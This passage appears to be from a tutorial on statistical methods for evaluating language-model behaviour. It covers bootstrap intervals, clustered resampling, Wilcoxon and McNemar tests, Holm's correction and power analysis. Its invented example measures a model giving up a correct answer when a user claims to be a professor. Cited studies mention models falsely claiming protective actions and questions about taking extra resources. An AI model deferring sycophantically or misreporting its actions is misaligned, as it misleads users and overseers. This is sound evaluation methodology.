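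A bootstrap for the effect in these 12 scenarios keeps every scenario and resamples the 20 responses to each version. The pooled analysis in the middle row has no sensible use, because it includes the variation between scenarios but divides it by 240 responses, as though each response came from a new scenario.

According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Conversely, if evaluators care only about a fixed benchmark but calculate the standard error from the spread between questions, their interval will be too wide. Keller and colleagues favour a third approach, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. On their data from 22 models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods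 did, but it requires more assumptions about how the questions vary.

Published evaluations often use the narrower target without stating it. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) points out that the intervals in OpenAI's system cards come from resampling a model's attempts at each problem, a method that OpenAI warns "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, also counts only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Its published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also counted the variation between tasks and between the software set-ups used to run the models, none of the 16 pairs was clearly separated. He advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

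### Scenarios that nobody sampled

Treating scenarios as random is easiest to justify when they were drawn at random. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, came close to this. They took recorded interviews from a public corpus, kept the 48 in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, and randomly drew 100 stretches of conversation in which every turn had at least five words. Their intervals therefore describe how models handle conversation that meets those conditions, and extending the results to text messages would need a separate argument.

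Most behavioural evaluations have no such corpus to draw from. Somebody writes 12 scenarios, or asks a model to write them. An interval over scenarios is still useful because it estimates how much the result would vary if the same author wrote another 12 in the same way. Whether it also describes what happens in real conversations depends on how closely the scenarios resemble them, which the interval can't measure. If every scenario in the invented study is a trivia question, the bootstrap will never draw one about a medical dose. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech, so its estimates will be precise but incomplete.

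An interval over hand-written scenarios is still useful, although some critics call it meaningless and say evaluators should treat the list as fixed. Readers will generalise from either interval, because hardly anyone cares about 12 invented conversations for their own sake. The interval over scenarios is wider than the fixed-list interval because it includes at least the variation among the scenarios the author wrote.

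An evaluator can also bring the study closer to random sampling with little extra work. For example, they can write down the rule for an eligible scenario, collect a few hundred candidates that satisfy it, and use a random number generator to choose which ones to test. The rule then defines the population, and the random choice prevents the author from favouring scenarios in which the effect seems likely.

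### Redrawing whole families

The bootstrap described so far treats scenarios as independent, but they often come in families because an author fills in one template several times, takes several questions from one source, or writes several about one topic. Scenarios in the same family tend to produce similar results, so six variations on a template provide less evidence than six independent scenarios.

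To allow for this, the computer draws families with replacement and includes every scenario in each family drawn. If the families differ in size, a resample may contain more or fewer scenarios than the study, and the computer averages over all the scenarios in that resample.

The effect can be large. Take an extreme case in which the 12 invented scenarios turn out to come from four templates with three scenarios each:

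| Family (invented data) | Scenarios | Scenario differences | Family mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3, 6, 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| X | 1, 8, 12 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 2, 4, 9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Z | 5, 7, 11 | 0.0, −0.1, −0.2 | −0.1 |

The mean is still 0.15, but the standard error over the four family means is 0.104, almost twice the 0.057 for independent scenarios. An interval that also allows for having only four families runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Bootstrapping the families wouldn't help much, because the evaluator in effect has only four observations, which can produce only 35 different resamples. Economists often have the same problem, for example when their data come from a few regions. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) develops versions of the bootstrap for grouped data.

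In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used records of 682 training runs to test whether language models could predict how the training of other models would turn out. Some runs resumed or branched off from others and so shared part of their history. The team grouped runs by lineage and resampled whole lineages, so that runs with a common past were always included or left out together. Kaplan did the same with paraphrases. He wrote 30 questions about taking extra resources, put each in six wordings, and resampled the 30 questions instead of the 180 prompts.

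Deciding what counts as a family takes judgement. De Timmerman and colleagues redrew their 100 stretches of conversation individually, while acknowledging that stretches from the same interview share speakers and aren't fully independent. Redrawing whole interviews would have been stricter. Some groups, however, are not families. If an evaluator deliberately writes six scenarios about history and six about science, and wants a conclusion about those two subjects only, the subjects are fixed, and the computer should draw six scenarios from each subject every time.

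*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of results with one row per item and can resample whole groups. The evaluator still has to supply the group labels, and it is much easier to record each scenario's template while writing it than to work it out later.

### Several models on the same scenarios

An evaluator testing several models should draw one set of scenarios for each resample and use it for every model. De Timmerman and colleagues did this in each of their 10,000 resamples. A resample with many difficult conversations then lowers every model's score, so the comparison between models keeps the benefit of pairing.

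Suppose a second model has a paired contrast of 0.08, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.19. The first model's interval excludes zero and the second's doesn't, but this doesn't show that only the first model defers to professors, or that the two models differ. To compare them, the evaluator subtracts one model's scenario difference from the other's within each scenario, then bootstraps the 12 results. The resulting interval may well include zero.

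Each additional comparison increases the chance of at least one false positive. De Timmerman and colleagues named five comparisons in advance and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so each comparison needs a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. If the invented contrast had been one of five, its 99% interval would run from −0.03 to 0.33 and no longer exclude zero.

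The correction should cover every comparison the evaluator made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas re-examined published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons, and after he corrected for all of them, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. He regards three as an upper limit because he had only overall scores and could not pair the models' answers.

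Resampling scenarios also leaves the models fixed. Results from three models from three companies can show that the effect occurs in those three, but they can't be used to estimate how language models behave in general. Reporting each model's contrast separately is therefore more informative than averaging them.

### Small samples

With 12 scenarios, the percentile interval is too narrow. It divides the sum of squared deviations by 12 instead of the usual 11, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating how much scenarios vary from only 12 differences. Student's t distribution accounts for that uncertainty by replacing the multiplier 1.96 with 2.20, which gives 0.15 ± 2.20 × 0.057, or 0.02 to 0.28. The percentile interval is about 15% narrower. If differences in the population follow a normal distribution, a percentile interval from 12 of them will contain the true mean about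 91% of the time (its coverage) instead of 95%.

Two older refinements of the bootstrap try to do better. In the studentized bootstrap, the computer calculates both the average and its standard error in each resample, and records

t* = (resample average − 0.15) / resample standard error

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* then replace −1.96 and 1.96. The interval runs from d̄ − t*₀.₉₇₅ × SE to d̄ − t*₀.₀₂₅ × SE, where SE is the standard error from the original 12 differences. This method estimates the multipliers from the data, and in the invented study it gives an interval close to the one from the t distribution. It can be erratic in small samples, because a resample of nearly identical differences has a standard error near zero, which can make t* very large.

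The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa, keeps the ordinary averages but reads off different percentiles. For each end of the interval it uses the percentile

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ converts a normal score into a probability and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias term z₀ is zero if half of the resample averages fall below the original estimate. The acceleration a measures how lopsided the differences are:

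a = Σ(d_i − d̄)³ / ( 6 [Σ(d_i − d̄)²]^(3/2) )

If z₀ is zero and a is 0.05, the interval runs from the 3.7th to the 98.5th percentile, which moves both ends upwards.

BCa helps when a measure is close to a limit. De Timmerman and colleagues used it because some of their scores were nearly perfect. One model found 98% of the target grammatical features, with an interval of 90% to 100%, which extends four times as far below the estimate as above it. In the invented study, the 12 differences happen to be symmetrical around 0.15, so a and z₀ are both zero and the interval is still 0.04 to 0.26. BCa corrects for asymmetry, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only 12 scenarios.

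None of these methods can make up for something missing from the sample. Suppose the professor's title can make the model give up its answer in only one scenario in 20, and the model never gives it up otherwise. A set of 12 scenarios has a 54% chance of including none where the title matters. Every difference would then be zero, so all 10,000 averages would be zero and the bootstrap interval would run from zero to zero.

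Formulas that rely on the normal distribution are unreliable in the same situation. The usual justification for the multiplier of 1.96 is the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution. In the conference paper *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the resulting intervals are usually too narrow on small evaluations. They offer alternatives, including a Bayesian method for comparing two models on yes-or-no items.

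Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also advises strongly against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. He simulated small evaluations, some from artificial distributions and some from small subsets of real benchmark results, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The bootstrap intervals he tested, which included the percentile, studentized and BCa versions, were almost always too narrow. For paired yes-or-no results, none reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. For other kinds of score, the only exception was the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each redrawn value, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues did less well in the worst cases than an older formula by Bonett and Price, and deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

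For averages of paired differences on a continuous scale, the closest match to a scenario difference, Arawjo recommends an interval that combines the t distribution with a logit transformation, which stretches the ends of a bounded scale. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the invented study.

Arawjo's results cover only the distributions he chose to simulate, and they leave out evaluations with several responses per item, which he postponed to later work. A scenario's rate averaged over 20 responses is smoother than a single yes or no, so his worst findings may not apply in full. Even so, an evaluator with a dozen scenarios should report the t interval, here 0.02 to 0.28, and use the percentile interval as a check. The bootstrap is more useful with a hundred or more scenarios, and for measures with no simple formula for the standard error.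 It also makes families of scenarios easy to handle if there are many of them.

### Uncertainty that redrawing scenarios misses

A study usually runs with one grader and one set of wordings. If another grader would have produced a different contrast, redrawing the scenarios can't reveal it, because every resample contains the same grader's verdicts. Messing estimated how much error of this kind evaluations leave out. He varied the model that did the grading and the phrasing of the prompts, then compared the usual standard error with one that included the extra variation. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one, so an accurate interval would be between two and three times as wide. (Kaplan cites a range of 40% to 60%, which comes from an earlier version of Messing's paper.)

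Collecting more items can make this problem worse. Messing took 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and had three models grade each contest under five prompts. He treated the average over all 15 combinations of grader and prompt as the truth and checked how often a 95% interval from a single combination contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 contests but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the extra contests narrowed the interval around the result for one grader and one prompt, which differed slightly from the average.

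Messing's percentages may not carry over to a paired contrast, where grading errors common to both versions largely cancel. The wording of the professor's claim is a bigger worry. If it is the same in every scenario, it will be the same in every resample, and the interval will not reflect how much the result would change with other wordings.

When a model does the grading, Messing projects that averaging over several graders helps more than any other single change. He also recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of error in a particular evaluation. Three graders are too few to bootstrap, but an evaluator can have each one grade the same 480 responses and report the three contrasts next to the interval. If the contrasts are 0.14, 0.15 and 0.17, the choice of grader hardly matters, but if they are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, the interval over scenarios leaves out much of the uncertainty.

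## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test as a check

The t interval and the bootstrap interval both describe the mean difference, which one or two scenarios with very large differences can change a lot. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, uses only the sign of each difference and the rank of its size. The largest difference gets the same rank whether it is slightly larger than the next one or many times larger. An evaluator can run the test on the same scenario differences to check that the result doesn't depend on a few extreme scenarios.

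### The calculation by hand

Scenario 5 of the invented study has a difference of zero, which has no sign, so the evaluator drops it. The evaluator then ranks the other eleven differences by absolute size, starting from 1 for the smallest. Four scenarios tie at 0.1 and occupy ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average of those ranks, 2.5.

| Absolute difference (invented data) | Scenarios where the rate rose | Scenarios where it fell | Rank of each |
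|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 4, 9 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 1, 8, 12 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 | none | 9 |
| 0.4 | 6 | none | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | none | 11 |

The ranks of the two scenarios where the rate fell add up to W− = 2.5 + 6.5 = 9. The ranks of the nine where it rose add up to W+ = 57.

If the professor's title has no effect, each of the eleven differences was as likely to be negative as positive, which makes 2¹¹ = 2,048 equally likely patterns of signs. W− is 9 or less in 36 of them: 1 with no negative differences, 14 where only one, two or three of the 0.1s are negative, 4 where only one 0.2 is, 16 where only one 0.2 and one 0.1 are, and 1 where only the 0.3 is. Another 36 patterns are equally extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 72/2,048, or about 0.035.

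Some researchers add an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation, which is (W+ − W−)/(W+ + W−), or 0.73 in the invented study. It measures how consistently the ranked differences fall in one direction. If every difference shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would still be 0.73. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) uses it to compare pairs of models across 24 test configurations.

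### What the test asks

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, according to the documentation of SciPy, a free scientific library for Python. A difference of +0.2 is then as likely as one of −0.2. This symmetry holds if the tested feature has no effect at all, because swapping the labels of the two versions would change nothing.

Papers often describe the test more loosely. *No One Fits All* (2026), a study of prompting in different languages, presents it as a test of whether the median difference is zero, which is correct only if the differences are distributed symmetrically. Without symmetry, according to the course notes *Sign-Rank Test*, the test can have the wrong error rate for both the mean and the median, even in very large samples. Li and Johnson (2014) point out that statisticians use the same name for a test of symmetry and a test of the median of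 a symmetric distribution, which share a statistic, and propose giving the two tests different names.

The distinction matters when a feature slightly lowers the rate in most scenarios and greatly raises it in a few. Suppose 12 of 13 scenarios have a difference of −0.05 and the other has a difference of +0.60. The mean difference is exactly zero, but W+ is 13 and W− is 78, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. The test correctly detects that the feature has an effect, but an evaluator would be wrong to report a change in the average rate.

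### Related tests on the same data

Three other tests use the same differences but keep more or less of the information in them.

| Test (invented data) | What it uses | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Directions only | 0.065 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Directions and ranks | 0.035 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Directions and sizes | 0.035 |
| Paired t-test | Directions and sizes, assuming a normal distribution | 0.02 |

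The sign test is the coin-toss calculation from earlier, with nine rises out of eleven changes. It suits data where the evaluator trusts the direction of each difference but not its size.

The sign-flip permutation test reverses the signs of the actual differences in every possible pattern and recalculates the mean each time. The p-value is the share of patterns with a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one. The test suits a study whose main question is about the mean. Chandrahas's library checks every pattern for up to 12 scenarios and draws patterns at random for larger sets. In the invented study, the 36 patterns in each tail happen to be the same ones the Wilcoxon test counts, so the p-values match.

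The t-test has the lowest p-value but is the most sensitive to an extreme scenario. If the rate in scenario 10 had risen from 0.1 to 1.0 instead of to 0.6, the mean difference would have grown to 0.18, but the t-test's p-value would have risen to about 0.04 because the standard error would have grown proportionally more than the mean. The other three p-values would not have changed.

Arawjo compared these tests in simulations of small evaluations. On artificial continuous scores, the sign test detected real differences in 44% of comparisons, and the other three did so in about 54%. He recommends the Wilcoxon test for numerical scores, partly because it is slightly more conservative in small samples. For real benchmark scores, he created the no-effect condition by randomly swapping the two scores for each item, which makes the differences symmetric. Those simulations therefore don't cover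 cases where the mean difference is zero but the differences are lopsided.

If the evaluator collects only one yes-or-no response per version, every difference is −1, 0 or +1, so the nonzero differences are all the same size and can't be ranked. McNemar's test, published by the psychologist Quinn McNemar in 1947, excludes the scenarios where both versions had the same outcome and checks whether the rest split evenly. Suppose another invented study has 100 scenarios. The model abandons its answer only for the professor in 15, only for the ordinary user in 5, and behaves the same way towards both in 80. If the title had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4.1% of the time.

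This exact version of McNemar's test is a sign test on the scenarios where the outcomes differ. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proves that if the scenarios are independent, the one-sided form keeps the false positive rate within the chosen limit, however many of them have differing outcomes. The exact test tends to be too cautious, so Arawjo prefers the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives a p-value of about 0.027 here.

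McNemar's test doesn't suit the main invented study. An evaluator could arbitrarily pair the 20 responses to one version of a scenario with the 20 responses to the other, but testing all 240 pairs together would treat responses to the same scenario as independent.

### The smallest p-value a study can reach

With n nonzero differences, the most extreme result is that all of them have the same sign. Two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns meet this condition, all positive and all negative, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2ⁿ. The minimum is 0.0625 for 5 pairs, 0.031 for 6, 0.016 for 7 and 0.0078 for 8. A two-sided test on 5 pairs therefore can't be significant at the 0.05 level.

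In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models on speech addressed to children and tested how they handled new words. One pre-registered hypothesis required a significant Wilcoxon test in each of nine combinations of model size and training length. Each test had five pairs, one for each random starting point. All nine gave p = 0.0312, which Cacioli identifies as the minimum for five pairs in the same direction. This is the minimum for a one-sided test, 1/32. The two-sided minimum is 0.0625, so with a two-sided test the hypothesis would have failed whatever the models did. A plan with so few pairs therefore has to specify a one-sided test and the predicted direction.

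Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied how often models claim to have taken protective actions that they cannot take, such as calling the police. Eight models each received the same incidents in two forms, as one person's account and as an exchange between the people involved. On average over six incidents, every model made more false claims in response to the exchange, and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.0078. Lee notes that this is the smallest p-value possible with eight pairs, and that the test verifies that the direction is consistent but does not estimate the size of the effect.

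The increases in Lee's study ranged from 14 percentage points for Qwen to 87 for Claude, with a mean of 52. The p-value would have been the same if every model's rate had risen by only one point. Running 100 sessions per condition made each model's rate more precise, but more sessions could not have lowered the p-value because the test's sample size is the number of models. Although every model's average rose, there were exceptions in individual scenarios. In a dispute over a poolside seat, for example, Qwen's rate of false claims fell from 100% to 37%.

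*StatABench* (2026), a test of statistical analysis by language models, compared a strong and a weak model's average scores on seven criteria to check that its model grader could distinguish them. The stronger model scored higher on all seven, which gives p = 0.016. The paper describes the difference as significant despite the small sample, but doesn't mention that this is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give with seven pairs. All seven comparisons also rely on the same grader and the same three tasks. A grader with a general preference for one model would probably favour it on every criterion, so the comparisons are not seven independent pieces of evidence.

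The same problem arises with scenario families. If the 12 invented scenarios came from only four templates, the evaluator would average the differences within each template and test four values. The smallest possible two-sided p-value would then be 0.125.

Random sign flips also set a minimum p-value, which is 1/(number of draws + 1). In Chandrahas's comparison of nine models, five of the eight gaps between neighbours have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036. This is the minimum for 9,999 draws, 0.0001, multiplied by the number of comparisons, 36. The uncorrected values would probably have been much smaller with more draws.

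### Zeros and ties

Differences of zero are common when each rate comes from few responses. If the true rate is 0.3 in both versions, the observed rates will be equal about 14% of the time with 20 responses per version, 27% with 5 and 58% with 1. Ties in the size of the nonzero differences are common too, because a rate from 5 responses can only move in steps of 0.2.

Statistical programs differ in how they handle zeros. By default, SciPy discards them before ranking. The statistician John Pratt objected to discarding zeros because lowering every difference slightly can then, paradoxically, make a positive result more significant. His method ranks the zeros with the other differences but leaves their ranks out of the sums. SciPy offers it as an option, and JMP's *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* (2021), a help page for a commercial statistics program, describes an adjustment for zeros based on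 it. A third method splits the zeros' ranks equally between W+ and W−. In the invented study, Pratt's method changes the exact p-value only from 0.035 to 0.036, but the choice of method can matter more when there are many zeros.

Ties change the p-value as well. Standard tables are for untied ranks, and with eleven ranks they give 0.032 when W− is 9. Software can also break ties by accident, because rounding errors in subtraction can give equal differences different ranks, as SciPy's documentation warns. For example, a computer gets −0.19999999999999996 for 0.5 − 0.7 and 0.20000000000000007 for 0.8 − 0.6. If the evaluator enters the invented rates without rounding the differences, W− comes out as 7 instead of 9, and the exact p-value for those ranks is about 0.018, half the correct value. Subtracting the counts of responses, which are whole numbers, avoids the problem.

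Whichever method the evaluator uses, they should report the p-value with the number of scenarios where the rate rose, stayed the same and fell, here 9, 1 and 2. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the changes came from 12 scenarios or from 200. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives such counts for comparisons between settings of a question-answering system on 585 questions. The researchers chose the Wilcoxon test because it doesn't use the exact values of their ratings from 1 to 5, but ranking the differences still assumes that a rise from 1 to 3 is the same size as one from 3 to 5.

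### When the ranks and the mean disagree

Suppose that, of ten scenarios, eight have a difference of −0.05 and two have a difference of +0.60. The mean is +0.08, so the behaviour became more common on average. But W− is 36 and W+ is 19, so the rank test result is in the direction of a decrease.

*Wilcoxon signed rank test and its requirements*, a thread on the mailing list for the statistics language R, explains that the test checks whether the median of the averages of all pairs of differences is zero. If each difference is also paired with itself, the ten scenarios give 55 averages, of which 36 are negative and 19 are positive, the same values as W− and W+. However large the two large increases are, they can make only the averages that include them positive.

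Neither result is significant with ten scenarios, but both would be with 60 in the same proportions. The t interval for the mean would run from 0.01 to 0.15, while the rank test would indicate a decrease with a p-value of about 0.04. Neither calculation is wrong, because the mean estimates how much more often the model will show the behaviour across situations like these, and the ranks come closer to describing what happens in a typical situation.

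An evaluator who had not chosen between the tests in advance could report either an increase or a decrease and support it with a significant result. The choice also matters in less extreme cases. In the main invented study, the sign test is not significant at the 0.05 level, but the other three tests are.

The plan must therefore name one primary analysis. If the estimand is the average difference in behaviour rates, the primary analysis should be the paired contrast with its interval, and the Wilcoxon test should be the check. The plan should also specify what the evaluator will report if the two analyses disagree. A reasonable rule is to report both, base the conclusion about the average on the interval, and publish every scenario difference so readers can see what caused the disagreement. If the interval lies above zero but the signed ranks have a negative sum, a few scenarios are responsible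 for the increase and deserve a follow-up study. A Wilcoxon p-value of 0.06 alongside an interval that barely excludes zero is only a minor disagreement.

### Holm's correction for several hypotheses

When a study tests several features, the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, makes real effects harder to detect. In 1979 Sture Holm published a less severe procedure that also keeps the chance of any false positive within 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. At the first result above 0.05, the evaluator stops and treats that hypothesis and all later ones as not significant.

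Suppose the invented study had registered two further hypotheses about what makes the model give up its answer:

| Feature (invented data) | p | Multiplied by | Holm-adjusted p | Bonferroni-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user sounds upset | 0.004 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| The user objects twice | 0.020 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| The user claims to be a professor | 0.035 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.105 |

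All three hypotheses pass with Holm's correction and only one with Bonferroni's. The last Holm value is 0.040 instead of 0.035 because an adjusted p-value can't be lower than the one before it. For the same reason, three gaps of different sizes in Chandrahas's comparison all have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. If the p-value for objecting twice had been 0.030, doubling it would have given 0.060. The procedure would have stopped there, and the professor hypothesis would have failed too, even with the same p-value.

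Holm's guarantee has a short proof. Suppose k of the features have no effect. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k hypotheses remain, so its p-value has to be 0.05/k or less to count as significant. The chance that any of the k p-values falls that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. The tests don't need to be independent, which is useful when they all use the same scenarios.

Researchers disagree about which hypotheses to group together when correcting for multiple tests. Cacioli applied no correction across four registered hypotheses, because each addressed a separate theoretical prediction. That is defensible if readers judge each claim separately, but the chance that at least one of the four is a false positive is higher than 5%. Requiring all nine combinations to pass needed no correction, because a false positive is less likely when every test has to succeed.

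A correction can also make a study's own safeguards too lenient, because it makes flaws harder to find. Yang and Wang checked whether superficial features of their engineering problems gave away which ones were impossible. They wanted no significant results and found none after Holm's correction, but they acknowledge that the sample size limited what the tests could detect. An evaluator running this kind of check should also report the uncorrected p-values.

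For comparing every pair of several models, Arawjo recommends other procedures, such as Shaffer's when there are fewer than 30 items. Shaffer's procedure refines Holm's by using logical links between the comparisons. For example, if models A and B are equal and B and C are equal, A and C must be equal too. Hypotheses about separate features have no such links, so Holm's procedure is enough for them. The Wilcoxon check doesn't count as an extra hypothesis, provided that the plan never lets a significant Wilcoxon result override a primary analysis that failed.

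## How many scenarios and how many responses

The t interval in the invented study runs from 0.02 to 0.28, too wide to tell a trivial effect from a large one. The evaluator can narrow it by adding scenarios or by collecting more responses to each one. Which works better depends on where the variance in the scenario differences comes from.

### Splitting the variance

Part of the variance of 0.0391 is response noise, the randomness in the model's responses. The rest is real variation between scenarios, because the professor's title has more effect in some than in others.

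A rate p from K independent responses has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. Using the observed rate for p slightly underestimates this variance on average, and dividing by K − 1 instead of K corrects that. For scenario 3, with rates of 0.4 and 0.7, the sampling variance of the difference is (0.24 + 0.21)/19, or 0.0237. The average over all 12 scenarios is 0.0167, which leaves 0.0224 for variation between scenarios.

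The square root of 0.0224 is 0.15, so the title's true effect in a given scenario typically differs from its average effect by about 15 percentage points. A single scenario is weak evidence. In scenario 7 the rate fell by 10 percentage points, but the response noise in that difference has a standard deviation of 14 points, so the title may not lower the rate there at all.

Unlimited responses would remove the response noise and lower the standard error from 0.057 to √(0.0224/12), or 0.043. Doubling the scenarios to 24 and keeping 20 responses per version would lower it to √(0.0391/24), or 0.040. The table gives the standard error for other designs.

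| Responses per version (invented data) | 12 scenarios | 24 scenarios | 48 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 80 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Unlimited | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.022 |

The invented study used 240 responses per version. Five responses to each of 48 scenarios would have given the same precision as unlimited responses to each of 12 scenarios.

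### When more responses are the cheaper remedy

Let V be the variation between scenarios and S the response noise in a difference based on one response per version, which is 20 × 0.0167, or 0.333, in the invented study. With n scenarios and K responses per version,

SE² = (V + S/K) / n

For a fixed total of nK responses, this is smallest when K is 1. But somebody has to write each scenario and check its two versions, whereas another response costs only computing time. If a scenario costs as much as c pairs of responses, the cheapest design for a given precision has

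K = √(c × S/V)

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many people to interview in each town. In the invented study, S/V is about 15. If a scenario costs as much as 25 pairs of responses, the evaluator should collect about 19 responses per version. If it costs as much as one pair, about four are enough.

When K is well below S/V, most of the variance comes from response noise, and collecting more responses takes less work than writing more scenarios. With 12 scenarios and one response per version, response noise makes up 94% of the variance. Collecting five responses per version halves the standard error to 0.086, as would writing 36 more scenarios. If the title has the same effect in every scenario, V is zero and only the total number of responses matters.

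Miller advises increasing K, the number of answers per question, until the response noise is much smaller than the variation between questions. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of its average score by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

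### Noise measured across many models

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this split in tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models question by question, and separated prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model, enough to measure both kinds of noise closely.

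Most evaluators have far fewer answers, so they have to subtract the prediction noise from the observed variance, as in the calculation above. When Wang used only five answers per question and skipped this correction, the estimate of the data noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

In paired comparisons, the prediction noise (from the answers) was usually larger than the data noise (from the choice of questions). On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth when two training runs that started from the same model were compared on 500 programming tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would then make the two standard errors equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter. Wang suggests that pairing removes most of the data noise because models trained on similar data by similar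 methods find the same questions hard.

The table shows what pairing and averaging gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error (points) | Difference that just reaches p = 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
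| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either method alone helps little because it leaves the other source of noise in place. A true difference equal to a value in the last column would reach significance only about half the time. It would have to be about 1.4 times as large to reach significance 80% of the time.

Temperature also changes the split between data noise and prediction noise. On a test of reasoning about code, data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. These results support Miller's advice against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

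Wang studied only tests with correct answers and did not adjust for families of related questions. Two similar models may agree on which questions are hard, but a professor's title can matter greatly in one scenario and not at all in another, so behavioural contrasts may vary more between scenarios. The invented study fits Wang's pattern at one response per version, where S is 15 times V, but 20 responses per version remove most of the noise.

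Wang also warns that averaging can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of success on each of 100 questions and another has 61%, the difference will become significant with enough answers. The evaluator still needs an equivalence margin to decide whether one percentage point matters.

### The power calculation

Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the true effect has a given size. By convention, evaluators aim for 80%. At the 5% level, an estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. For 80% of estimates to pass that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. If s is the standard deviation of the scenario differences and δ the effect to detect, the study needs

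n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² = 7.85 × s² / δ²

The standard deviation in the invented study is about 0.20. With that value, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 32 scenarios, and detecting 0.05 takes about 126, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Using the t distribution adds about two scenarios to each figure.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the invented study it is 0.16, or about 0.18 with the t distribution, so 12 scenarios were too few to detect an effect of 0.10 reliably. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (With the corrected variance of 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

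The minimum detectable effect depends on the contrast as well as the number of scenarios. With one yes-or-no response per version, it is roughly 2.8 × √(p/n), where n is the number of scenarios and p is the share of them in which the two versions have different outcomes. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this formula for a test of video understanding, and so treats a gain of 3.0 points in one comparison as more informative than a gain of 3.5 in another with the same number of questions. Effects below about 70% of the minimum are "more often missed than found", because power is under one half, but the paper says this of any effect below the minimum.

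Correcting for several hypotheses raises the number of pairs needed. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, the smallest detectable difference with 100 pairs rises from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations after correction for 666 comparisons. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take about three times as many pairs.

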